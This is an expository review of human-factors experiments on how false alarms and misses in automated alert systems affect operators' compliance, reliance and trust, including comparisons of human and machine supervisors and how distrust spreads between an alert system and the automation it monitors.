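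Experiments on compliance and reliance usually give people two or more tasks at once, so time spent on one is taken from another. The aids in the following experiments monitor gauges or air traffic, and one also predicts, but none controls anything or monitors automation that does the operator's own task. The experiments therefore test only the alerting function of an automated supervisor. Researchers later came closer to the full concept by making RoboLeader, the Army's robot-team agent, prone to misses or false alarms.

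In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens had people fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch four gauges for system failures. An aid sounded an alert when it detected a failure. Two versions of the aid were 64 per cent reliable. Most of the errors were false alarms in one version and missed failures in the other. Rein and colleagues calculated two differences from unaided performance for each version. Performance was worse by 0.78 and 0.42 standard deviations with the false-alarm-prone aid, and by 0.43 and 0.68 with the miss-prone one. Only the larger difference in each pair was statistically significant. With an 80 per cent reliable aid, neither difference was significant.

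False alarms mainly harmed the response to system failures, and misses mainly harmed performance on the other tasks, as Meyer's distinction predicts. The results also suggested that false alarms reduced reliance, but the measures were too insensitive to establish this.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of student pilots in a similar simulation for *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005). The 39 volunteers flew with no aid, a perfect aid or one of two aids described as 60 per cent reliable. Over ten failures, the false-alarm-prone aid raised three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone aid raised one false alarm and missed three failures.

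| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected under high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time under high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of viewing time on the gauges under low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

Busy pilots with either imperfect aid detected fewer failures than busy pilots with no aid. Under low workload, every group detected every failure. The percentages are based on a handful of failures per pilot, but the pilots' eye movements help explain them. After an alert, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, while pilots with the perfect or miss-prone aid took about four. The false-alarm-prone aid also did little to reduce the time pilots spent looking at the gauges when it was silent, even though it alerted them to nearly every failure.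 Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made the pilots suspicious of the aid in general.

The strongest evidence that false alarms damage both behaviours comes from *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007). Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge that required mental arithmetic. Each completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a failure. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Earlier experiments had typically exposed each person to two or three errors of the main type, compared with 32 here.

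False alarms reduced compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid and 0.37 for those with the miss-prone aid. The false-alarm group was also less sensitive to failures (d′ = 2.04) than students without an aid (d′ = 3.03). Students with the miss-prone aid had a d′ of 2.61, not significantly different from that of the unaided group.

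Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by students' tracking error in the seconds before any failure or alert. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students using it could have ignored the gauge until an alert came. Their average tracking error was nonetheless 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students who had a perfect aid or none. The miss-prone group averaged 182, and the difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant.

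A simpler measure, how often students agreed with the aid, would have hidden this effect, because a student who looks at the gauge and finds nothing wrong gives the same answer as one who never looked. When the aid was correctly silent, students agreed with the false-alarm-prone aid 92 per cent of the time and with the perfect aid 93 per cent of the time.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people come to see the whole aid as unreliable. But the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between five and 12 seconds after the start, so students may instead have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alert that was almost certain to come. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because preparation should have made responses faster, but they were slower. However, students who expected a false alarm could have looked early and then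 checked again, which would have slowed their responses.

Wickens and Colcombe found a benefit from more false alarms. Their student pilots performed a tracking task while a traffic display warned them of aircraft that it predicted would come within three miles. Twelve pilots used an alert with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and another 12 used one with four false alarms for every miss. The second group was better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (d′ of 3.38 against 1.89). Their tracking error was also lower (245 against 274), which fits the prediction that fewer misses lead to more reliance. They responded about a second more slowly, but only in some conditions.

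The two groups' alerts had similar sensitivity, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. The comparison also relies on small groups from separate experiments. The results may still be compatible with those of Dixon and colleagues, because alerts in Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment were more often worth a response. About 70 per cent of them were true, compared with 56 per cent in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to settings where well under half of alerts are true, as in some air traffic systems.

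In a meta-analysis of 22 dual-task studies, Schuler found that people more often acted on alerts without checking when more of the alerts were true, and more often relied on silence when more of the silences were correct. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 students adjusted the two behaviours separately as they gained experience. These results support Meyer's prediction about the main effects. They don't rule out a smaller effect of false alarms on reliance on silence, because the meta-analysis related acting on alerts only to the accuracy of alerts, and reliance on silence only to the accuracy of silence.

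### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an aid when they would do better without it. In principle, an operator could ignore a poor aid and do no worse than with no aid, but its alerts still interrupt other work.

In a 2007 synthesis of 16 studies, Wickens and Dixon estimated the reliability below which an aid is more likely to harm performance than to improve it. They defined reliability as the share of all cases, both failures and normal ones, that the aid classifies correctly. According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon scored each of 35 comparisons by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it, then fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed zero at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

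These scores show whether a difference was significant but not how large it was. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each difference in 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero at 65 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent, and reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

All nine negative results came from two closely related experiments, one by Dixon and Wickens and the other by Dixon and colleagues. Without those results, there would be no crossing point to estimate. The kind of task also seems to matter. An aid with 67 per cent reliability greatly improved performance in an artificial visual search, while aids with 64 per cent reliability harmed performance in the drone simulation.

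A single reliability figure is especially misleading when failures are rare. If the steering fails in 1 per cent of checks, a supervisor that never raises an alert is 99 per cent reliable, even though it misses every failure. The supervisor in the base-rate example is 95 per cent reliable, well above any proposed break-even point, yet 84 per cent of its alerts are false.

Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they assessed Conflict Probe, which warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Conflict Probe passed the 65 per cent mark if they counted every harmless encounter it correctly ignored, and failed if they counted none. The share of alerts that are true would mean more to a controller, but the 12 studies showed no reliable relationship between that share and how much an aid helped.

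*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* also supports a break-even point somewhere in this region. It found that aids with 85 and 96 per cent reliability improved people's ability to detect signals, while an aid with 60 per cent reliability did not. People also gave the aids too little weight, which was nearly right for the least reliable aid but lost much of the benefit of the other two. Making an aid more reliable may therefore help less than the sensitivity figures suggest.

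In Schuler's meta-analysis, people switched from mostly checking alerts to mostly acting on them at once when about 70 per cent of alerts were true. The equivalent figure for silence was about 60 per cent. These figures describe what people choose to do, not whether the aid helps them. The data on checking came from only three articles for alerts and two for silence.

### The part that trust plays

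Trust seems a natural explanation for these effects. False alarms would reduce people's trust in alerts, misses would reduce their trust that silence means all is well, and their behaviour would change accordingly. Chancey and Handley (2016) tested this in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* with 88 people who flew a simulated aircraft and responded to a signalling system as a secondary task. Everyone used the system at both 90 and 60 per cent reliability. Participants were split by whether the system was prone to false alarms or to misses, and by whether the risk was high or low.

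The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance. Dixon and colleagues had not found this clean separation. Chancey and Handley then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each effect passed through participants' ratings of trust. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured no mediation for the effect of misses on reliance.

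Chancey and Handley argue that trust matters when people face a noticeable choice and depending on the system carries some risk. An alert makes the operator choose whether to respond. Silence doesn't force a choice, so an operator can get into or out of the habit of checking without ever considering whether the system deserves trust. The findings on risk fit this account, since particular aspects of trust, such as participants' views of the system's purpose, mediated effects only in the high-risk group.

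An earlier experiment with 44 people, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, gave a weaker result. Trust partly explained why people agreed more often with a more reliable system, but it did not explain how fast they responded or the differences between false-alarm-prone and miss-prone systems.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, using a simulated drone that had to avoid collisions. One of the researchers reported the results in a talk, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025). Participants trusted aids with 70 per cent reliability less than a perfect aid, whether the aids tended to miss problems or raise false alarms. False alarms lowered compliance more than misses did, while misses had the larger effect on reliance. Trust again mediated the effect on compliance but not the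 effect on reliance.

The experiments varied the errors but only measured trust, so they can't prove that lower trust caused the lower compliance. If the pattern is right, researchers will learn little from a trust questionnaire about whether operators still check while the alarm is silent. They would have to measure checking directly, for example by tracking eye movements.

### Graded alarms

A likelihood alarm has more than one level of alert, such as a warning for a possible failure and an alarm for a probable one. It adds a second threshold, but its sensitivity is no better than a plain alarm's because it uses the same readings. In the base-rate example, a plain alarm at the middle threshold raises 590 alerts, of which 16 per cent are true. If the designers add the high threshold from the same table, 182 of these become alarms, 46 per cent of them true, and 408 become warnings, 3 per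 cent of them true. The operator can then respond quickly to the alarms and check the warnings when there is time.

This arrangement had benefits in a simulated chemical plant, where 60 people decided whether containers were faulty while also ordering supplies. The plain and graded systems raised the same total number of alerts. When people could not check alerts, those with the plain system acted on about 70 per cent of them. Those with the graded system acted on 99 per cent of alarms and 31 per cent of warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. When people could check, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but the graded group checked only 37 per cent of alarms, while the plain group checked 92 per cent of alerts. The time saved helped the graded group process more orders.

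People ignored most of the warnings when they couldn't check them, so the graded system moved the loss of compliance to the lower level without removing it. Checks in this experiment were also quick and always correct, which is seldom true in a real control room.

Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from a third alert level. In their first experiment, tracking error was slightly higher with graded alerts than with plain ones (282 against 265). Their middle level marked aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, on either side of the limit for a conflict. It therefore flagged the cases that were hardest to judge but gave pilots little help in judging them.

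A simpler remedy is to tell people how accurate the alerts are, but in Schuler's research, participants who were told this adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who had to learn it from experience.

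## The comparison with a human supervisor

People's trust in an alert system seems to affect whether they act on its alerts, so it matters how errors change that trust. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that it changes much as trust in a person does. Unlike most automation, which does a task itself, an automated supervisor judges how well another system does one, which in a workplace is the job of someone in charge. If people see the automated supervisor as someone in that role, their trust in it should fall gradually after errors instead of dropping sharply at the first one.

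Maehigashi and colleagues proposed this after their experiment to explain why failures of the automation had not lowered trust in the alert system that monitored it. The experiment included no human supervisor for comparison, and the researchers asked participants how much they trusted each system, but not whether either seemed like a person.

Suppose a driver rates a lane warning system at 6 on a seven-point trust scale, and the system then misses a drift. If the hypothesis is right, the rating might slip to 5.5, and to 5 after another miss. If the driver reacts as people are thought to react to other automation, it might drop straight to 3. A researcher would need several ratings to tell these reactions apart, because a single final rating could also follow a sharp fall and a partial recovery. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) similarly points out that two people can have the same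 level of trust at one moment even though their trust changes in different ways.

The hypothesis holds only if trust between people falls gradually, trust in ordinary automation falls sharply, and giving a machine the job of supervising is enough to make people treat it like a person.

### Does trust between people fall gradually?

Maehigashi and colleagues base this premise on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, a standard account of trust at work. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. In the model, this willingness depends on the truster's general readiness to trust and on three judgements about the other party:

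- **Ability** is skill in a particular area. Someone may trust a colleague with technical analysis but not with an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately. Mayer and colleagues describe a possible mentor who is honest and highly capable but has no particular attachment to a junior employee. The employee may still not want to tell the mentor about mistakes, because the mentor might use the information in the company's interest rather than the employee's.

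People act on trust when it is greater than the risk they see in the situation. A manager who trusts an employee enough hands over an important task, and the result then changes the manager's view of the employee. If the employee does badly, the manager may attribute this to a lack of ability, benevolence or integrity.

The model doesn't specify how quickly trust changes. Mayer and colleagues write that a bad outcome lowers the truster's view of the other party, but they don't say that this happens gradually, and they leave how trust develops to further research. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also cites the 1995 paper when it describes trust between people as often evolving gradually.

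Under the model, trust in a human supervisor might survive an error, because an operator may doubt the supervisor's ability after a missed failure but still believe in their honesty and good will. Trust could also collapse suddenly, since a perceived lack of any one of these three qualities can undermine it. An operator who discovers that the supervisor saw the failure and hid it has good reason to lose trust at once.

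Some evidence suggests that the model fits human supervisors. *Antecedents of trust in supervisors, subordinates, and peers* surveyed 187 human resources professionals and found that the model applied to all three relationships in the title. This kind of survey can support the list of factors, but it can't show how fast trust falls after a mistake.

### Does trust in automation fall sharply?

The usual source for this premise is *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), which reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Students with little experience of an automated decision aid tended to think it reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

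One explanation is that people have a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines will be almost faultless, and so react strongly to any error. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues) notes that more recent research contradicts the earlier evidence for this schema.

A sharp fall in trust may also be brief. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) found that malfunctions in an automated vehicle lowered drivers' trust, but trust recovered as the drive continued without further malfunctions. Trust did not drop among drivers who had received clear information beforehand.

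In an often-cited 1996 study of a simulated process plant, Muir and Moray reported that any sign of incompetence reduced operators' trust in the automation, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A 2021 replication with a simulated pasteuriser produced different patterns, and FORRT's replication database entry, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, lists the replication as failed.

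Different expectations could produce both a sharp fall and a gradual one without any difference in the kind of trust. Suppose a driver is 90 per cent sure that a warning system is a good one, which misses one drift in 1,000, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is a poor one, which misses one in ten. The system then misses a drift. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, gives the chance that the system is good:

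(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.08

The driver should now be only 8 per cent sure that the automated supervisor is good. Suppose instead that a driving instructor is watching the lane. The driver starts out 90 per cent sure that the instructor is good, but expects a good instructor to miss one drift in 20 and a poor one to miss one in ten, the same rate as a poor automated supervisor. After one miss, the same calculation leaves the driver 82 per cent sure that the instructor is good.

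The driver reasons the same way both times, but confidence in the machine collapses because the driver expected much more of it. An experiment on the supervisor hypothesis would therefore have to give people equal expectations of the human and the machine, or it might measure only the difference in expectations. The findings of Kraus and colleagues fit this account, since drivers who know a vehicle's limits in advance have less reason to change their minds about the vehicle when it reaches one.

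### Comparisons of human and machine partners

A few experiments have compared human and machine partners directly. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, ran two experiments in which people controlled a simulated industrial process and could allocate tasks to a partner, either an automated system or a person. In the first, trust was related to allocation in the same way for both kinds of partner, but it was a weaker predictor of how much work people handed over when the partner was a person.

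The second experiment suggests one reason. How operators allocated tasks also depended on how trustworthy they thought they seemed to their partner, but only when the partner was human. For example, an operator might keep a task to avoid looking lazy to a human colleague.

Three experiments by de Visser and colleagues (2016) provide the best support for the idea that trust in a person is more durable than trust in a machine. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human agent, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined less when the agent was more human-like, especially when uncertainty was higher. When the agents also behaved in human-like ways to repair trust, the differences largely disappeared.

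These experiments varied how an agent looked and behaved, but not its job, which is what the supervisor hypothesis is about. All the agents gave advice, so the results can't show whether trust in a machine becomes as durable when it supervises another machine. A lane warning that consists of a tone and a red light has no face, voice or way to apologise. The advice also got worse gradually, whereas an automated supervisor might work perfectly for a month and then miss a serious failure.

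Other studies have given people human and automated advice at the same time. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) had 126 participants choose between conflicting suggestions from a person and an automated tool. Higher risk increased trust in the person, and a higher workload reduced trust in the tool, which suggests that people trust the two differently. *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors* (Merritt, Sinha and colleagues) found that people in an X-ray screening task often failed to use good advice, whether it came from a person or a machine.

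Madhavan and Wiegmann reviewed the wider literature in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007) and concluded that people tend to apply the norms of human interaction to intelligent machines, but still perceive and react to automated aids somewhat differently from human teammates. Maehigashi, Miwa and Terai, three of the researchers behind the supervisor hypothesis, also describe both common features and differences between trust in people and trust in automation in *Use of Automation and Role of Trust* (2014).

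None of these experiments compared a human with a machine as a supervisor that monitors, predicts or controls another automated system. The human and machine partners took over part of the operator's work or gave advice about it. A direct test would need four groups, so that the partner is either a person or a machine and either steers or watches a steering system and reports its failures. The partners would make errors equally often in all four groups, and participants would know in advance how often to expect them. If the hypothesis is right, trust in the human and the machine should fall at very different rates when they steer and at similar rates when they supervise.

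### How a machine differs from a person in charge

Robert Hoffman and colleagues warned in 2013 that the analogy with trust between people can mislead. The model that the supervisor hypothesis relies on, by Mayer and colleagues, gives one reason for caution, because it limits trust to parties who seem to act with a will of their own. They write that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust the weather. Similarly, a driver who thinks of a lane warning as a camera with a threshold may be estimating how often it fails rather than trusting it.

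Lee and See define trust more broadly to include machines. Their categories of performance, process and purpose correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence in a person. For a lane warning, these would be how many drifts it catches, how it detects them and what its designers built it to do. This makes trust in a machine easier to compare with trust in a person, but a machine in charge still differs from a human one.

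A human supervisor who misses a serious failure may have to explain it to an employer or a court, which gives them a reason to be careful and others a reason to rely on them. Li and colleagues note that nobody can hold an AI system accountable for its actions. If a lane warning fails, for example, the blame falls on the driver or the manufacturer.

Responsibility also complicates the hypothesis as an explanation of the result. People often hold a human supervisor responsible for the staff's work, and may lose confidence in a manager whose team keeps making mistakes. If people saw the alert system as a manager, repeated failures of the automation might have lowered their trust in the alert system too. A simpler explanation is that the alert system had not caused the failures and had reported many of them, so the failures gave people no reason to trust it less.

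A human supervisor may hide a friend's failure or exaggerate a rival's. A lane warning has no such motives, but its manufacturer's motives can affect how it works. A company that fears lawsuits over missed drifts, for example, might set the threshold so low that false alarms become common. Asking about a machine's benevolence can therefore make sense, but it is a question about the people who built it.

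Good behaviour is also weaker evidence of good will in a machine than in a person. According to Mayer and colleagues, strict controls at work can inhibit trust, because people attribute an employee's good conduct to the controls. Everything a simple alarm does follows from its design, so a year of correct alerts is evidence of its ability but not of good will.

The difference can help an operator who wants to check an automated supervisor. Mayer and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that employees under frequent surveillance may see it as a sign of distrust and retaliate, which leads to more surveillance. A driver can test a lane warning every morning without provoking this reaction.

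An operator can ask a human supervisor why they missed a failure. The answer may show whether the error is likely to happen again, since "I was on the phone" has different implications from "I can't see the markings in the rain". A plain alarm provides no explanation, so the operator has to guess the cause.

An explanation doesn't have to come from the machine, however, and it can make trust more durable without making it better calibrated. In the studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, students who learned why the aid might make errors trusted and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve this trust.

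A human supervisor can use knowledge from outside the task. For example, a supervisor who has driven past roadworks knows why the lane markings have moved, but a lane camera detects only the markings. RoboLeader, the robot-team agent, likewise can't respond to events that aren't reported to it.

A machine with such a gap will tend to fail whenever the same conditions return. If a camera misses a drift because of low sun, it may miss the next one on the same road at the same hour, whereas a person who missed a drift because of a moment's distraction may well catch the next. One error can therefore be stronger evidence of future errors in a machine than in a person, at least in those conditions, and a sharp loss of trust may be the correct response. The hypothesis is only a prediction that trust in a supervisor will fall gradually, and it leaves open whether a gradual fall is justified.

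One reply to these objections is that people treat machines socially whether or not it makes sense. Researchers call this the "computers are social actors" view, and Li and colleagues describe several findings in its favour. People apply gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices. In one study, they preferred robots that matched job stereotypes, such as medical robots that seemed female or extroverted and security robots that seemed male or introverted. Another study asked people to produce words and compare their meanings, and found that their concept of trust was much the same whether they were trusting people or automation.

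These findings make it plausible that an operator could respond to an alarm as if it were a colleague, but they don't show how fast trust falls after an error. They also create a problem for the supervisor hypothesis, which requires that people treat the supervisor more like a person than they do the steering system. None of the findings shows this difference, and if people treat machines in general as social beings, they should treat the steering system that way too.

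### When a second person does the monitoring

The comparison also assumes that a human supervisor is a good standard. Engineers install duplicate parts because independent parts rarely fail together, and nuclear plants, chemical plants and airlines often have more than one person monitor the same automation for the same reason. But Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, point out that people who work together know about each other, so their efforts aren't independent. People tend to make less effort in a group, which psychologists call social loafing.

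In the experiment, 36 participants, nearly all of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers and proposed actions. They could check each of its 144 diagnoses by opening two readings. Some participants worked alone. Others learned that a crewmate at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, and that only the team's result would count. The automation never made a mistake, so that participants would come to trust it as people trust highly reliable equipment.

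| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 (78%) |
| One person working with a crewmate | 85 (59%) |
| Both crewmates together | 125 (87%) |

If two people had each checked as often as a person working alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, together they would have covered about 137. The pairs covered 125, which was 13 more than a single person, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest benefit. But as the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more, while people with a crewmate checked slightly less. The two groups reported similar motivation, so asking operators whether they are making an effort may not reveal that they are checking less.

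Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, followed this with two experiments that also measured how many failures people found. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks than those working alone and found 25 per cent fewer failures. Together, the two team members did no better than one person. Pairs who expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as much as people working alone, and as a team they did better than a single person.

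Adding people could make the problem worse. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each additional person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15 per cent. A crew of two or three is more reliable than one person, but larger crews eventually become less reliable.

The crewmates in these experiments shared a task as equals. A dedicated human supervisor who is personally accountable for missed failures might do better, as the effect of individual feedback suggests. But adding a person does not guarantee the independent second check that designers may hope for, and an automated supervisor could match human monitoring and still fall well short of such a check.

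People also seem to put in less effort when the other checker is a machine. In a 2023 study from the Technical University of Berlin, which Emily Reynolds described for the British Psychological Society, 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Those who were told that a competent robot had already inspected the boards found fewer defects, according to Gizmodo. People respond similarly to a human crewmate, but the students needn't have seen the robot as a person, since anyone who knows that a person or machine has already made a reliable check has less reason to make another.

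## How trust spreads between the supervisor and the system it watches

An operator with an automated supervisor has to decide how far to trust two systems, and a fault in one can change the operator's trust in the other. Suppose a car's automated steering lets it drift out of its lane several times in a week, and the lane warning detects every drift. The driver has good reason to trust the steering less, but may also come to distrust the warning and the rest of the car, even though the warning worked. If the warning misses a drift, the driver may blame the warning, the steering or both.

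An operator with component-specific trust judges each machine by its own record, while one with system-wide trust treats separate machines as one, so a fault in one lowers trust in the others. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) uses "system-wide trust" even when the drop is unequal, as when an operator trusts the faulty machine least but also trusts the sound ones a little less than before.

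### An alert system that watches automation

Maehigashi and colleagues ran two experiments on this question in which university students did two tasks at once. On the display in front of them, the students watched Ts and Ls scroll downwards and pressed a key when a mirror-image L crossed a marked zone. On a display to the right, an automated system steered a small circular vehicle along a scrolling line. The system occasionally stopped steering for ten seconds, and the vehicle veered off the line unless the student took over with the arrow keys. Students lost points for errors in either task.

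An alert system monitored the automated line-tracing and flashed a red frame around the search window when the tracing failed. It did not predict or correct failures. When the tracing recovered, a message appeared in both windows and the student handed control back to the automation.

In the first experiment, 40 students each completed three 12-minute trials. In each trial, the automation failed four times for 21 of the students and eight times for the other 19. Every student used three versions of the alert system, in varying order. One caught every failure, one missed half, and one caught every failure but also raised as many false alarms as there were failures. After each trial, the students rated their trust in the automation and in the alert system separately, on a seven-point scale.

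In this design, the students who saw more failures of the automation also saw more errors by the alert system. The second experiment, with 38 students and four trials of ten and a half minutes, separated the two. For the first four and a half minutes of each trial there was no alert system, and the automation failed once for 20 students and five times for the other 18. The students then rated the automation and worked with the alert system for six minutes, which were the same for both groups. The alert system caught all five failures in one trial and two of five in another. In each of the other two trials there were two failures and it caught both, with no false alarms in one trial and three in the other.

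The table gives the results as partial eta squared, calculated from the published test statistics. This is the share of the variation in an outcome that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors. Where the second experiment has two figures, one comes from an analysis of the trials with five failures and the other from an analysis of the trials with two.

| Cause | Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
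|---|---|---|---|
| More failures of the automation | Lower trust in the automation | 0.12 | 0.42 and 0.29, before the alert system came on |
| More failures of the automation | Lower trust in the alert system | 0.003, not significant | 0.002 and 0.02, not significant |
| Errors by the alert system | Lower trust in the alert system | 0.61 | 0.78 for misses, 0.83 for false alarms |
| Errors by the alert system | Lower trust in the automation | 0.35, due to misses | 0.09 for misses (p = .06), 0.04 for false alarms (not significant) |
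| Fewer failures of the automation | Slower response to a true alert | 0.05, not significant | 0.17 and 0.10, for the first alert |

Missed alerts lowered trust in both the automation and the alert system, while false alarms lowered trust only in the alert system. Failures of the automation did not detectably lower trust in the alert system. In the second experiment, students who had come to trust the automation more were slower to respond to the first true alert.

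### Did failures of the automation leave trust in the alert system intact?

The hypothesis that people trust an automated supervisor much as they trust a human one is based on a non-significant result in a small sample, which does not show that trust was unaffected.

The experiment was also much better at detecting spread in one direction than in the other. Each student used all three versions of the alert system, so the experiment could measure the effect of alert errors by comparing each student's ratings across versions. It measured the effect of the automation's failures by comparing two separate groups of about 20 people, whose ratings may have differed for other reasons.

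The cause was also weaker in that direction, since doubling the number of failures from four to eight lowered trust in the automation itself by only about 0.7 standard deviations. If a third of that loss had spread to the alert system, an experiment of this size would have had about one chance in nine of detecting it. Also, neither group used automation that worked perfectly. If the first failure causes most of the loss of trust, trust in the alert system would be about equally low after four failures or eight.

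The second experiment adds little on this point. In that trial, the automation's extra failures came before the students had an alert system. By the time they rated it, the two groups no longer differed significantly in their trust in the automation, so there was little distrust left to spread to the alert system.

Even if the null result is correct, it may have a simple cause. A warning system can only prove itself when the steering fails. Suppose a student starts with no idea what share of failures the alert system catches. A standard estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of catches and two to the number of failures:

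estimated hit rate = (catches + 1) / (failures + 2)

When the alert system missed half the failures, students with eight failures per trial saw four catches, for an estimate of 5/10, or 50 per cent. Those with four failures saw two catches, for an estimate of 3/6, also 50 per cent. When it missed nothing, the estimates were 90 per cent with eight failures and 83 per cent with four. A student who judged the alert system purely on its record would therefore trust it about equally in both groups, or slightly more when the automation was worse, whether or not the alert system resembled a human supervisor.

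### Why would a missed alert lower trust in the automation?

The evidence that distrust spreads from the alert system to the automation is stronger, but it comes mostly from the first experiment, where the effect was clear (p < .001). In the second experiment the effect was marginal (p = .06), although Maehigashi and colleagues counted it as confirming their prediction. A p-value just above the usual .05 limit is compatible with a real but smaller effect, so the second result neither confirms nor contradicts the first.

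The automation failed equally often whether or not the alert system reported the failures, so its performance justified the same rating in both cases. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that students who noticed a missed alert began to watch the line-tracing themselves. The students would then have seen its failures, and people's trust in automation is thought to drop sharply when they see it fail. The experiments can't confirm this explanation because they did not record where the students looked.

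A missed alert also makes the same failure last longer. Suppose a student takes two seconds to respond to an alert and does not notice a failure without one. With eight failures and a perfect alert system, the vehicle spends 16 seconds off the line. If the alert system misses half of them, four failures last two seconds and four last the full ten, for a total of 48 seconds. The vehicle spends three times as long off the line, even though the automation has failed no more often. The message announcing the automation's recovery would have drawn the student's attention to the missed failures, but too late to save the points.

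Students may also have judged the two systems as a pair, which would be reasonable. Whether a driver can safely look away from the road depends on both the steering and the warning. If the steering fails in 1 per cent of bends, a warning that catches 95 per cent of failures leaves one unreported failure in 2,000 bends, while one that catches half leaves one in 200. The steering is equally reliable in both cases, but a driver who relies on it without watching the road runs ten times the risk with the weaker warning. Someone who reads a question about trust in the steering as a question about that risk should give a lower rating after missed alerts, even without confusing the two systems. Maehigashi and colleagues describe the students as having confused their trust in one system with their trust in the other, but separate ratings of the two systems can't distinguish confusion from a sensible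 judgement of the pair.

Both explanations fit the lack of any spread after false alarms. After a false alarm, the vehicle is still on the line, and the student checks the line-tracing and finds it working, which is, if anything, slight evidence that the automation is reliable.

### Does trust in the automation slow the response to alerts?

An operator who trusts the automated steering may respond slowly to a warning from its supervisor because a failure seems unlikely. If so, the supervisor would lose some of its benefit when the automation is reliable, since operators would respond most slowly to alerts about systems that rarely fail.

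The finding appeared only in the second experiment, and only for the first alert after the unaided phase. By the last alert, both the finding and the difference in trust had disappeared. This fits the idea that trust causes the delay, but practice could produce the same pattern. Students whose automation had just failed five times had taken over by hand up to five times in the previous few minutes, while the others had needed to only once. The first group had therefore recently used the arrow keys and had recent reason to expect another failure. To separate trust from practice, researchers could show everyone the same number of failures and change trust another way, such as by telling half of them that the automation had since been repaired.

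### Aids side by side

Most research on how distrust spreads has used machines that work side by side without monitoring each other. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people carry out a simulated drone flight while monitoring two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, with levels of 100, 85 and 75 per cent according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one overall estimate of reliability rather than judging each separately.

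With two gauges, the poor aid made up half the system, so a low opinion of the whole system was fairly accurate. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges in 2010, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one, and dropped the flying task in case divided attention had caused the effect. According to Rice and colleagues, trust was still system-wide. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) report on a four-gauge task with aids that were 70 or 100 per cent reliable. Information about the aids and feedback on their performance improved people's results, but how often people agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

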